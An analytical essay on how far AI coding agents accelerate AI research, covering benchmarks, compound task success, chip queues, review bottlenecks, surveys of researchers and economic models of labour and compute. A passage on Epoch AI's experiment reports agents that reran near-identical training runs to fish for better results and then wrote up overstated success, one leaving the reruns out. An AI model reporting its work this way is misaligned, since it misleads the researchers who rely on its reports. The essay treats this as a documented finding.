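Newer models are close to the maximum score on that benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table that records METR's runs as successes or failures, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of 97%, compared with 62% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Google had used the benchmark to assess Gemini 3 Pro, and probably built its larger suite because models were nearing the top score on the old one. It is unclear whether the seven public problems are among Google's 74. But Argon came out eight months after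 Opus 4.6 and still failed about half its runs on Google's suite, so Google's tasks are very likely harder, or its pass marks stricter. A model's score on one suite is a poor predictor of its score on the other.

### Longer and more complex tasks

Google also reported on 1,389 agent runs, in which agents succeeded less often as tasks became longer and more complex. It's unclear whether these runs were on the benchmark or on the lab's real internal work. This matters because benchmark tasks have fixed rules for success, while employees choose which real jobs to give agents. If they keep the hardest jobs for themselves, the agents' success rate will be higher than it would be on a random sample of the lab's work.

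A simple model explains why a task's length would matter in either case. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work, measured by the time a person would need. If it completes half of all four-hour tasks, it will complete 84% of one-hour tasks, 25% of eight-hour tasks and about 6% of sixteen-hour tasks. Real agents can notice and undo some of their mistakes, so their success rates fall more slowly. Complexity can make the rates fall faster, since a change to ten parts of a system can go wrong in more ways than a change to one.

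This is one reason the share of tasks that agents complete can be much larger than the share of work they do. In a set of ten tasks, for example, five might take a person an hour each and the other five might take eight hours each. An agent that completes only the five short tasks has a success rate of 50%, but it has done five of the 45 hours of work, or 11%.

Success also depends heavily on the type of task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported OpenAI's figures for its own agents, which completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). An agent that attempted equal numbers of these two kinds of task would succeed 52% of the time, which describes neither kind well. OpenAI's 46% is close to Google's half, but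 the companies used different tasks, so the similarity is weak evidence that their agents are equally good.

### From one task to a whole project

Suppose a project has five steps, each depending on the one before: preparing data, changing the training code, running a small experiment, fixing what broke, and repeating the experiment on a larger model. If an agent has a 50% chance of success at each step and nobody corrects its mistakes, it will complete the project in about 3% of attempts (0.5⁵).

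By the same calculation, moderate gains on single tasks can greatly increase how often an agent finishes a whole project. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 27%, and at that success rate per step it would finish only about one attempt in 700. Argon's score is less than twice as high, but it would finish about 22 times as often.

Retries help even more. If the agent can tell that a step has failed and try again, a 50% chance of completing it becomes 75% with two tries and 87.5% with three. The table gives the chance of finishing all five steps, assuming the agent always recognises a failure and the tries are independent.

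| Success rate per try | One try per step | Up to two tries | Up to three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.14% | 2% | 9% |
| 50% | 3% | 24% | 51% |
| 80% | 33% | 82% | 96% |

Agents also need far fewer tries to finish a long project when each stage has its own test. On a five-step project with unlimited retries, an agent with a 50% success rate at each step needs two tries per step on average, or ten in all, if it can check every step. If it can check only the final result, it needs 32 complete attempts on average, or 160 steps.

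But the tries may be far from independent. A 50% success rate across many runs could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the other half. In the second case, retries don't help, and the agent would finish about 3% of such projects however often it tried. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and Google could show where by publishing each task's success rate over repeated runs.

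Checks are also imperfect. Suppose a reviewer accepts all good work but misses one in five failures, and the agent retries each step until the reviewer accepts it. Of every ten tries, five are good and five are bad. The reviewer accepts the five good ones and one bad one, so a sixth of the accepted steps are bad. Every project is now finished, but only 40% contain no bad steps. The completion rate would look excellent, and the lab might not discover the flawed projects until it had built on their results.

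People can also do the steps that agents fail. If each of the five steps takes a person eight hours, the project takes 40 hours by hand. If an agent tries every step first and fails half of them on average, a person spends five hours checking the results, at one hour per step, and an average of 20 hours redoing the failed steps. The human work falls to 25 hours, so an agent that almost never finishes the project alone could still save more than a third of the labour. This is one way a lab could get real help from its agents while people remained involved in nearly everything.

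### A function and a codebase

Benoit Schillings, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, described a similar gap between small and large jobs in a talk to software engineers. According to AI Engineer's *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind* (2026), an account of the talk, Schillings called models' current ability to write small pieces of code "superhuman syntax generation". When Gemini writes a function (a short, self-contained piece of a program), Schillings rarely expects to improve on it.

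Schillings contrasted this with joining a company and having to change 35 million lines of existing PHP, a programming language common on websites. The programmer has to understand the system, find the part responsible for the behaviour in question, and divide the change into manageable pieces before writing much code. Schillings thinks models are still learning to do this. Some design choices also have consequences that are visible ten years later, so a test that lasts a few hours cannot establish whether an agent chose well.

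These are one researcher's impressions, not measurements, but the researcher's team works on the coding ability of Google's models and the researcher has good reason to be enthusiastic about it. The impressions also fit the finding that success fell with complexity, and they help explain how AI can write most of Google's code while agents make only a small share of its pull requests alone.

Schillings also predicted that within a year people would let models write code without inspecting it, much as programmers no longer read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code. Agents would have to be far more reliable for that than the benchmark results suggest they are. To finish a five-step project 90% of the time with no checks, an agent would have to succeed at about 98% of the steps, and a twenty-step project would require about 99.5%. Automatic tests could do some of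 the checking, and Schillings would like models to write in stricter programming languages that rule out more errors, but neither would catch a program that works as specified and still does the wrong thing.

### Why these abilities are getting harder to measure

METR got mixed results when it tested public models on a wider range of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates in November, including the "time horizon", which is roughly how long people need for tasks that a model can complete half the time. Before the update, METR's plot showed the time horizon of the best recent models doubling about every four months. The update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

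The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, as its own researchers do, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when models a year earlier had been clearly below it. This is a little hard to reconcile with the staff's view of the designs, but perhaps a design could meet the bar by being competent, even if it wasn't useful.

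Training may explain much of the difference. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics, but less well for choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether a choice was good. Newsroom America also noted OpenAI's finding that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, whose tasks were easier to do and to check. Google RE-Bench may be more realistic than that suite, but its engineering tasks still have a clear test of success, and agents are likely to be best at that kind of work.

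Longer tasks cost more to measure because METR has to pay skilled people to do them to find out how long they take. Fox wrote in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* in the spring of 2026 that the longest time horizon was 12 hours, close to the most that METR's tasks could then measure. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach 48 hours in another eight months, and each person would need more than a working week to do one task. METR's update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long some of them would take people. If an estimate is twice the true length, a model that completes the task gets credit for twice as much work as it did.

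Judgement is also difficult to measure, because an expert has to read each proposed evaluation and experts disagree, whereas a computer can easily time a script thousands of times. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A lab might therefore see rapid progress on the tasks it can score but have only a vague idea of progress on the others, even if those are the tasks holding back its research.

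As a partial remedy, Schillings proposed using tasks with no maximum score. For example, a model could write a program to compress ten megabytes of code, and its score would be the size of the program plus the size of the compressed file. A lower score is always better, so the task can still separate two models that would both pass an ordinary test. But this only works for problems that have a number to minimise.

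Another approach is to measure how much faster people work with a better model. METR (2026) reported in February that this had become harder too, because many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, and it is unclear how much of their time to count toward each. In November, METR tried to avoid this problem in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) by giving every participant the same task, speeding up a fine-tuning script, and counting only the hours they actively worked. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

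Opus 4.6 had already passed nearly every run on the public RE-Bench, so a success rate could hardly have shown that difference. But the pilot compared two models and had no group without AI, so it doesn't measure the total benefit of using AI. It also covered only one task, which had a clear score. The effect could be much smaller in work where people spend most of their time deciding what to do.

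## Where the bottlenecks are once coding is automated

A researcher with an idea for a better model spends only part of the project writing code. For example, a researcher might suspect that a language model learns more if it sees the hardest training examples last. They first have to decide whether the question is worth several weeks of work, and then design an experiment, such as training two small models on the same examples in different orders. Once the code is ready, the job waits for free chips and then runs. If the two models differ only slightly, the researcher has to work out whether the idea is weak, the code has a bug or the difference is due to chance. Colleagues then review the code and the result, and the people responsible for the next model decide whether to include the change.

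Google DeepMind asked twelve of its senior research leaders about AI's part in its research. They said AI could increasingly handle well-defined tasks with results that are easy to check, but open-ended tasks still needed people. This fits the Argon report's finding that humans remain involved.

The table applies the leaders' distinction to the imaginary project. Its durations are invented and assume that AI cuts the coding from ten working days to one.

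| Step | Days before | Days after | Who or what it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 3 | 3 | People (open-ended) |
| Designing the experiment | 4 | 4 | Mostly people |
| Writing the code | 10 | 1 | Mostly AI, with people steering |
| Waiting for chips | 5 | 5 | Hardware |
| Running the experiment | 8 | 8 | Hardware |
| Diagnosing the result | 5 | 5 | People and AI |
| Reviewing | 3 | 3 | People and AI |
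| Deciding what goes into the next model | 2 | 2 | People (open-ended) |
| Total | 40 | 31 | |

Coding used to be the longest step, taking a quarter of the project's time, and now takes about 3%. If AI doubled its coding speed again, the lab would save half a day. Cutting the diagnosis from five days to four would save twice as much.

Some commentators, though not Google, call this pattern "Baumol's cost disease". The economist William Baumol pointed out that performing a string quartet takes as many people and as much time as it did two centuries ago, while factories make goods with far less labour. Musicians' wages still have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to goods. Similarly, the parts of research that AI can't speed up become a larger share of the whole. But Baumol's argument is about costs, and a lab also cares about elapsed time. Thirteen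 of the remaining 31 days are spent waiting for chips and running the experiment, which costs very little in wages.

### How far to trust the twelve leaders

Research leaders see the whole process, including decisions that no test of agents covers. But someone who hasn't debugged a training run in years may misjudge how much of that work an agent can do. Twelve leaders is also a small sample. Even if Google had picked them at random and all twelve had agreed on some point, up to about 22% of its research leaders could still disagree, at the usual 95% confidence level.

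METR examined a similar survey at Anthropic in a May 2026 review. Anthropic wanted to know whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Most of its tests had become too easy to settle this, so it relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* treats the small sample as only a minor problem. METR had more serious doubts about whether employees can judge AI's effect on their work at all. A larger sample wouldn't correct a misjudgment that all the employees share. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had cut their working time by about 20%, when AI had actually increased it by 19%.

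The answer options were another serious problem. The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same answers as 16 who each put it at 1%. METR wanted to add an option such as "<1%", or to let employees enter any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have pushed people towards low answers. Its title named the safety level, and its opening told employees that their answers would help to rule that level in or out. The main question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people still gave higher answers at first, and Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they meant. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but following up on just the worrying answers can only lower the result. One of the five never directly answered the question,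 and METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no.

METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. It based this largely on outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a field of research.

The doubts about sample size and calibration apply equally to Google's survey of twelve leaders. Whether the other doubts apply depends on the exact questions and answer options, which a lab can easily publish. But Google also had its capability index and its tests of agents, so its conclusion depends less on a survey than Anthropic's did. The leaders' comparison between kinds of task is also more trustworthy than an estimate of total speed-up, because leaders who overrated AI equally on every task would still rank the tasks correctly. The comparison agrees with METR's own tests, in which models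 did worse at work that requires judgement.

METR also argued that AI progress could speed up enormously even if people still set the overall direction, provided AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results. This objection applies to Google's finding that humans remain involved. In the table, choosing the question, designing the experiment and deciding what to include take nine days out of 40. A lab that automated everything else, and somehow had unlimited fast chips, could finish the project more than four times as fast while people still made those decisions.

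### Waiting for chips

Labs have a limited number of chips, so faster coding can lengthen the queue for them. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length. If the cluster is busy for a fraction u of the time, the average wait is u / (1 − u) times the average job length. With jobs that average one day, the wait is four days when the cluster is busy 80% of the time and nine days when it is busy 90% of the time. Researchers who code faster could cause that increase by submitting just an eighth more experiments. If they submit more than the cluster can run, the queue keeps growing.

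A real lab can do better than this by putting important jobs first and cancelling unpromising ones. But the model explains how a team could write code ten times as fast and get results hardly any sooner.

Coding agents also use chips. Udinmwen reported that some AI researchers were running up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for autonomous coding agents. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that would keep about 320 chips running all day. The real number is probably smaller, since the price of using a model usually includes a margin, but that is still a lot of hardware for one person's agents. A lab has to decide whether those chips are more useful for writing code or for running experiments.

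Scientists outside AI labs have also reported a growing backlog of untested ideas. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and academic partners, surveyed over 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and said they mostly spent that time on more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. These are self-reports, which have the weakness that METR described. The bottleneck may also differ from the one in AI research, since a chemist may be waiting for lab space rather than a computing cluster.

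### Checking the work

The same arithmetic applies to reviewers. A reviewer who spends 95% of the day on reviews has almost no slack for a busy week, while one who spends 80% has some. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes this happening at Google's Office of the CTO, where people and agents work together on software. Coding became so fast there that the bottleneck moved to reviewing and integrating code. This is one team's experience, reported on a blog that also advertises Google's AI products.

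*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise. This suggests that quality held up, but the order also gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests. Even if the revert rate stays the same, twice as many pull requests means twice as many mistakes for the firm to deal with. The revert rate also leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

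MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. A 180% rise means more than twice as much coding per release. Each release might contain more improvements, but downloads didn't rise to match the extra coding, so users apparently didn't value the software that much more. This agrees with what Chen and Stratton found across firms.

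Neither He and colleagues nor Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied AI research, which differs from ordinary software development in ways that could help or hurt. Code for a small experiment may need to work only once, while a product's code needs to work for years, so a lab can skip much of the review for experiments and save it for code that will go into a major training run. But users often complain about bugs in a product, while a bug in an experiment may just produce a wrong number that looks plausible.

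An experiment at Epoch AI showed how agents can add to this checking. Owen and Bye (2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*) gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method, which seems to have been copied from earlier work, achieved at most 15% of SDPO's gains once they allowed for its slower training.

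Both models' write-ups suggested more success than this. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and reported favourable results, which can make a useless method look good. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. Someone who read only the write-ups could easily have put a worthless method into the next model, so Owen and Bye concluded that people would have to check all of the agents' research carefully.

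The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of the newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but neither matched its result. Fable 5.1 began implementing SDPO and abandoned it after several experiments went badly. Because SDPO had worked in the original paper, the problem was more likely Fable 5.1's implementation or settings than the idea itself, and the model probably misdiagnosed the failure. One task can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that diagnosing failed experiments will delay some projects even when a model already has a good idea to try.

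Academic scientists also check AI's work selectively. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 scientists, who asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests. They did this more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. If the same holds in AI labs, the checking will fall mainly to the most skilled people, whose time is the hardest to increase.

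### Whether people will keep choosing the experiments

There is now good evidence that AI can do some parts of "research taste" as well as experts can. Research taste means knowing which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Researchers often say it will remain a human strength for longer than coding.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the choice of experiments separately from coding. A model or a human expert received a research problem and decided what to try, and the same coding agent carried out every experiment and reported the results. The agent wasn't told whether it was working for a person or a model. The eight problems included selecting training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, within an overall limit of 120 hours.

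The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the subject first, and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. Only the best expert attempt at each problem counted.

The main measure was how much chip time a model needed to match the expert. A model that took 20 hours to pass the score an expert reached after the full 40 was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The likely range was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were so few problems. But the comparison was strict, since it set the average of the model's runs against the best of about three experts.

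An advantage of that size would matter a great deal to a lab short of chips. In the earlier queue example, jobs wait an average of nine days when the cluster is busy 90% of the time. If better choices let researchers answer the same questions with chip time cut by a factor of 2.3, the cluster would be busy only 39% of the time, and the average wait would fall to less than a day. The lab would presumably start more projects and fill the queue again, but it would learn more from the same hardware.

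Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Growth in the models' final scores relative to the experts' didn't speed up in the same way. Those scores doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period from 2023. So models' efficiency at reaching a good result is improving faster than their ability to reach better results than before, and a lab that wants to beat everyone else's models needs both.

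Jaffe and Sherburn also deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and a clear score, which are on the checkable side of the distinction that Google's research leaders drew, and they set the question themselves. Their result is strong evidence that designing experiments won't remain a human job in such cases, but weaker evidence about research where a result takes a month to arrive or nobody agrees on how to score it. Forecasts depend heavily on whether the result carries over to that kind of research. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

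Models did much worse when they had to propose research without running anything. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave AI agents the literature in four fields of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The agents' ideas matched the published ones only 18% as well as the published papers matched one another. The agents often found the same problems as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches.

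A proposal can be good even if nobody has published anything like it, so Zhong and colleagues asked experts to compare proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts thought the AI proposals were less likely to succeed, and rated the ones that matched no human paper lowest. This makes it hard to argue that the agents had found good directions that people had missed, although the experts were predicting success and nobody had run the projects.

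The matching score is an odd measure of ability. In machine learning systems, one of the four fields, the older Llama 4 Scout scored between 4% and 6% in three of its four set-ups, while the much newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never scored above 2.5%. Perhaps vaguer proposals match published work more easily. Several of the models were also small and cheap, so their low scores may be weak evidence about Opus 5.5.

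Even so, the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. The agents in *IdeaTaste* had to commit to an approach on paper, whereas the models in *TasteVal* could try something, see that it failed and change course. An agent with mediocre first guesses can do very well if testing each one takes an hour on one chip, but would do badly if each test took a thousand chips for a week. People will therefore probably keep control of large experiments for longer than small ones, even if both require the same sort of judgement.

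Deciding what goes into the next model is the extreme case. Suppose a lab has ten promising changes, each of which helped a small model when tested separately. They can be combined in 1,024 ways, and some that help alone will interfere with one another or stop helping at full scale. The lab can afford only a few large runs, so someone has to judge which combination is worth the money. Neither AI systems nor people can get much practice at this, and people often get it wrong, as the candidates that Google discarded for its delayed flagship suggest.

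## How much faster research should get when coding is automated

If AI made coding four times as fast and nothing else changed, a lab's models would probably improve only about 7 to 9% faster. This estimate comes from a three-step calculation with illustrative inputs, none of them Google's. A gain that small would be hard to see on an index as noisy as Google's, so a lab can let AI write most of its code and still see no change in its rate of progress.

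### From faster coding to faster researchers

The first step uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about how much a whole job gains when one part of it gets faster. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applied it to scientific research. Suppose coding takes a share c of a researcher's time and becomes k times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. A day's work then takes 1 − c days for the other tasks and c/k days for the coding. The labour uplift, which is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it, is

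labour uplift = 1 / (1 − c + c/k)

If coding takes up 30% of research time (c = 0.3) and becomes four times faster (k = 4), research speeds up by a factor of 1/0.775, or about 1.29. Even if coding took no time at all, the factor would be only 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

A code share of 75% would give a k of 4 under generous assumptions. If every line used to take equally long, and the three quarters that AI writes now takes people no time, coding takes a quarter of the time it did. In practice, people spend time steering agents and reviewing their code, so k would be lower for the same amount of code. The value of c is a guess. Kwa (2026), in a METR note on researchers at Anthropic, used 0.5, roughly the median of the values people told Kwa were reasonable.

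### From faster researchers to better models

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumed that labour and experiment compute matter about equally to algorithmic progress, and combined them with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs several inputs:

speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

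Doubling both labour and chips doubles the speed, but doubling only one multiplies it by 1.41. If AI multiplies labour by 1.29 and the lab has no more chips than it would have had anyway, algorithms improve about 1.14 (√1.29) times as fast.

The third step adjusts for growth in training compute, which faster coding doesn't supply. If better algorithms account for half of all progress, a 14% speed-up in algorithms makes overall progress 7% faster. If they account for two thirds, overall progress is 9% faster. Cotra's figures imply a share between these two, and Ho and colleagues' estimate is close to half.

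Progress that is 7 to 9% faster adds about 0.1 points a year to an index that rises 0.1 points a month. The table shows how the result changes with c and k.

| Coding's share of time (c) | Coding speed-up (k) | Labour uplift | Algorithmic speed-up | Overall speed-up | Extra index points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 1.29 | 1.14 | 7–9% | 0.08–0.11 |
| 0.3 | Unlimited | 1.43 | 1.20 | 10–13% | 0.12–0.16 |
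| 0.5 | 4 | 1.60 | 1.26 | 13–18% | 0.16–0.21 |
| 0.5 | Unlimited | 2.00 | 1.41 | 21–28% | 0.25–0.33 |

Even in the last row, where researchers used to spend half their time coding and now spend none, the gain after a year is about the same as Argon's lead over the trend.

### What it would take to double the pace

Cotra worked backwards to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled a lab's overall progress, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest. Progress from training compute doesn't speed up, so algorithms would have to improve three times as fast if they account for half of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they account for two thirds. Cotra widened this to between two and three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain. Squaring those numbers gives a labour uplift of about four to nine.

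An uplift of nine is much more than the gain from giving every researcher a team of nine, because nine people get in each other's way and can't do nine times as much useful work. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

By Amdahl's law, faster coding alone could give researchers a fourfold uplift only if coding used to take at least 75% of their time, and a ninefold uplift only if it took at least 89%. If AI has doubled the pace of progress anywhere, it is very likely helping with much more than code.

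Diminishing returns raise the requirement further. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Labs have kept up a steady pace by hiring more people and buying more chips. If progress speeds up, the easy ideas run out sooner, and a lab needs its labour to grow faster just to stay at the new pace. Hiring can't provide that growth, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising. Cotra guesses that after several months of doubled progress, the uplift would have to be about ten.

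This also means that a fixed uplift speeds up research only temporarily. If AI raises labour uplift to 1.29 and it stays there, algorithms improve 14% faster at first, but the extra speed gradually disappears as ideas get harder to find. For a rough calibration, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assumed in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been tripling every year. On that assumption, 14% more effort eventually leaves algorithms 14% more efficient than they would otherwise have been, which is about six weeks of progress. The lab would keep that six-week lead but go back to improving at its old rate. Progress should therefore continue at a steady rate even at a lab where AI is permanently useful, unless AI's usefulness keeps growing quickly.

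### Where the saved time goes

Amdahl's law assumes that each project needs as much code as before. But when code is faster to produce, researchers may use more of it, for example by testing ten versions of an idea instead of two. If they keep spending the same share of their time on coding, and the Cobb-Douglas formula describes how code and other work combine, the labour uplift is k^c. With c at 0.3 and k at 4, the uplift is 1.52, compared with 1.29 under Amdahl's law, and overall progress is 12 to 15% faster.

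Kwa used this reasoning to estimate the uplift at Anthropic, which reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half their time, the uplift is √8, or 2.83. Kwa found that this estimate hardly changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work. But if every project needed a fixed amount of code, as Amdahl's law assumes, even instant coding could at most double the total code. So either researchers now work in a way that uses much more code, or a lot of the new code isn't worth much.

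The second explanation is probably part of the answer. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for the middle of that range brings Kwa's estimate down to about two. People also use AI to write things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram at METR of all the dependencies between a project's tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce so much code of very low value. Kwa still thinks 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate for Anthropic, though others at METR disagree. Google's 75% can't replace Anthropic's eightfold figure in this calculation, because a share doesn't show how much the total has grown.

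Coding agents can also take chips away from experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If agents at the imaginary lab take 10% of the chips that would otherwise run experiments, algorithms improve 1.08 times as fast (√(1.29 × 0.9)), and the lab loses almost half the gain. If agents take 22%, the lab loses nearly all the gain.

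### Whether labour can replace compute

Giving labour and compute equal weight may overstate labour's contribution. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute's weight at about two thirds, based on its estimated share of research spending and assuming that firms in a competitive market spend on each input in proportion to what it adds. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, a researcher on Google's own Gemini team had earlier guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute", which corresponds to a similar weight of 0.7.

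A larger dispute is whether a lab with a fixed number of chips faces a limit on how fast its research can go. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula, where enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, research has a maximum speed that no amount of labour can exceed. The table shows how many times faster algorithms would improve under three sets of assumptions.

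| Labour uplift | Equal weights | Two-thirds weight on compute | Equal weights, elasticity of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.29 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Unlimited | No limit | No limit | 5.0 |

The elasticity of 0.7 is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses it to argue that limited compute would soon stop AI research from accelerating on its own. The article also notes that programmers have been automating their own work for decades, first with libraries of ready-made code and then with AI tools, without any explosion in research. Epoch AI admits that all this evidence is low-quality, and factories do seem a poor guide to AI labs.

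Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues the opposite. A factory gains little from extra workers without extra machines, but a lab with plenty of labour can run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the bad ones early. More efficient algorithms also let it run more experiments on the same chips. Davidson calculates that elasticities from the wider economy imply a maximum speed between 2 and 100 times today's pace, but finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would reach less than 10 times. Ruling out the lower figures is a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and someone who expects strong bottlenecks could accept them. Davidson is also uncertain, and gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

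*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and the labs used much more of it per employee. These trends alone imply an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute can easily replace each other. But the models were also growing, so a realistic experiment needed more compute each year. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a lab could run, the elasticity came out at about zero, which would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

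The 27 observations can't show which version is right, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If the true ratio differed from the assumed one by the same factor every year, the error would matter little, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort the second result.

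An elasticity of zero is hard to believe. Forethought points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so labs have been able to run fewer and fewer experiments near full size. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, and it didn't. But small experiments can miss some of the most valuable ideas. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose benefits appear only at large scale.

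Ho and Whitfill want labs to test this by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic about such experiments, arguing that today's AI can't yet do the whole research process, so its contributions will run into diminishing returns that a fully capable system might avoid. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Google could have asked its twelve research leaders this question.

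The dispute hardly matters for Google's finding, because with an uplift of 1.29, algorithms improve 9 to 14% faster across all three sets of assumptions in the table. The assumptions start to matter when the uplift is large. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling at Anthropic as evidence against the strongest bottleneck views, but still thinks compute could become a limit later.

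### When AI takes over more than coding

A little help with everything else can matter more than any further improvement in coding. Suppose coding is four times as fast, as before, and AI also makes the other 70% of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast. The labour uplift rises from 1.29 to 1.63, which is more than the 1.43 that instant coding would give. Overall progress is then 14 to 18% faster.

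If AI does a share of the work in no time and people do the rest at their old speed, the work gets done 2 times as fast when AI does half of it, 10 times as fast when AI does 90%, and 20 times as fast when AI does 95%. Going from 90% to 95% adds more speed than going from 0 to 90%. A lab could automate most of its research and make only moderately faster progress, then speed up sharply as AI took over the last few tasks. The steady line on Google's index is good evidence about how much AI has helped so far, but it provides little evidence about when that sharp speedup might come.

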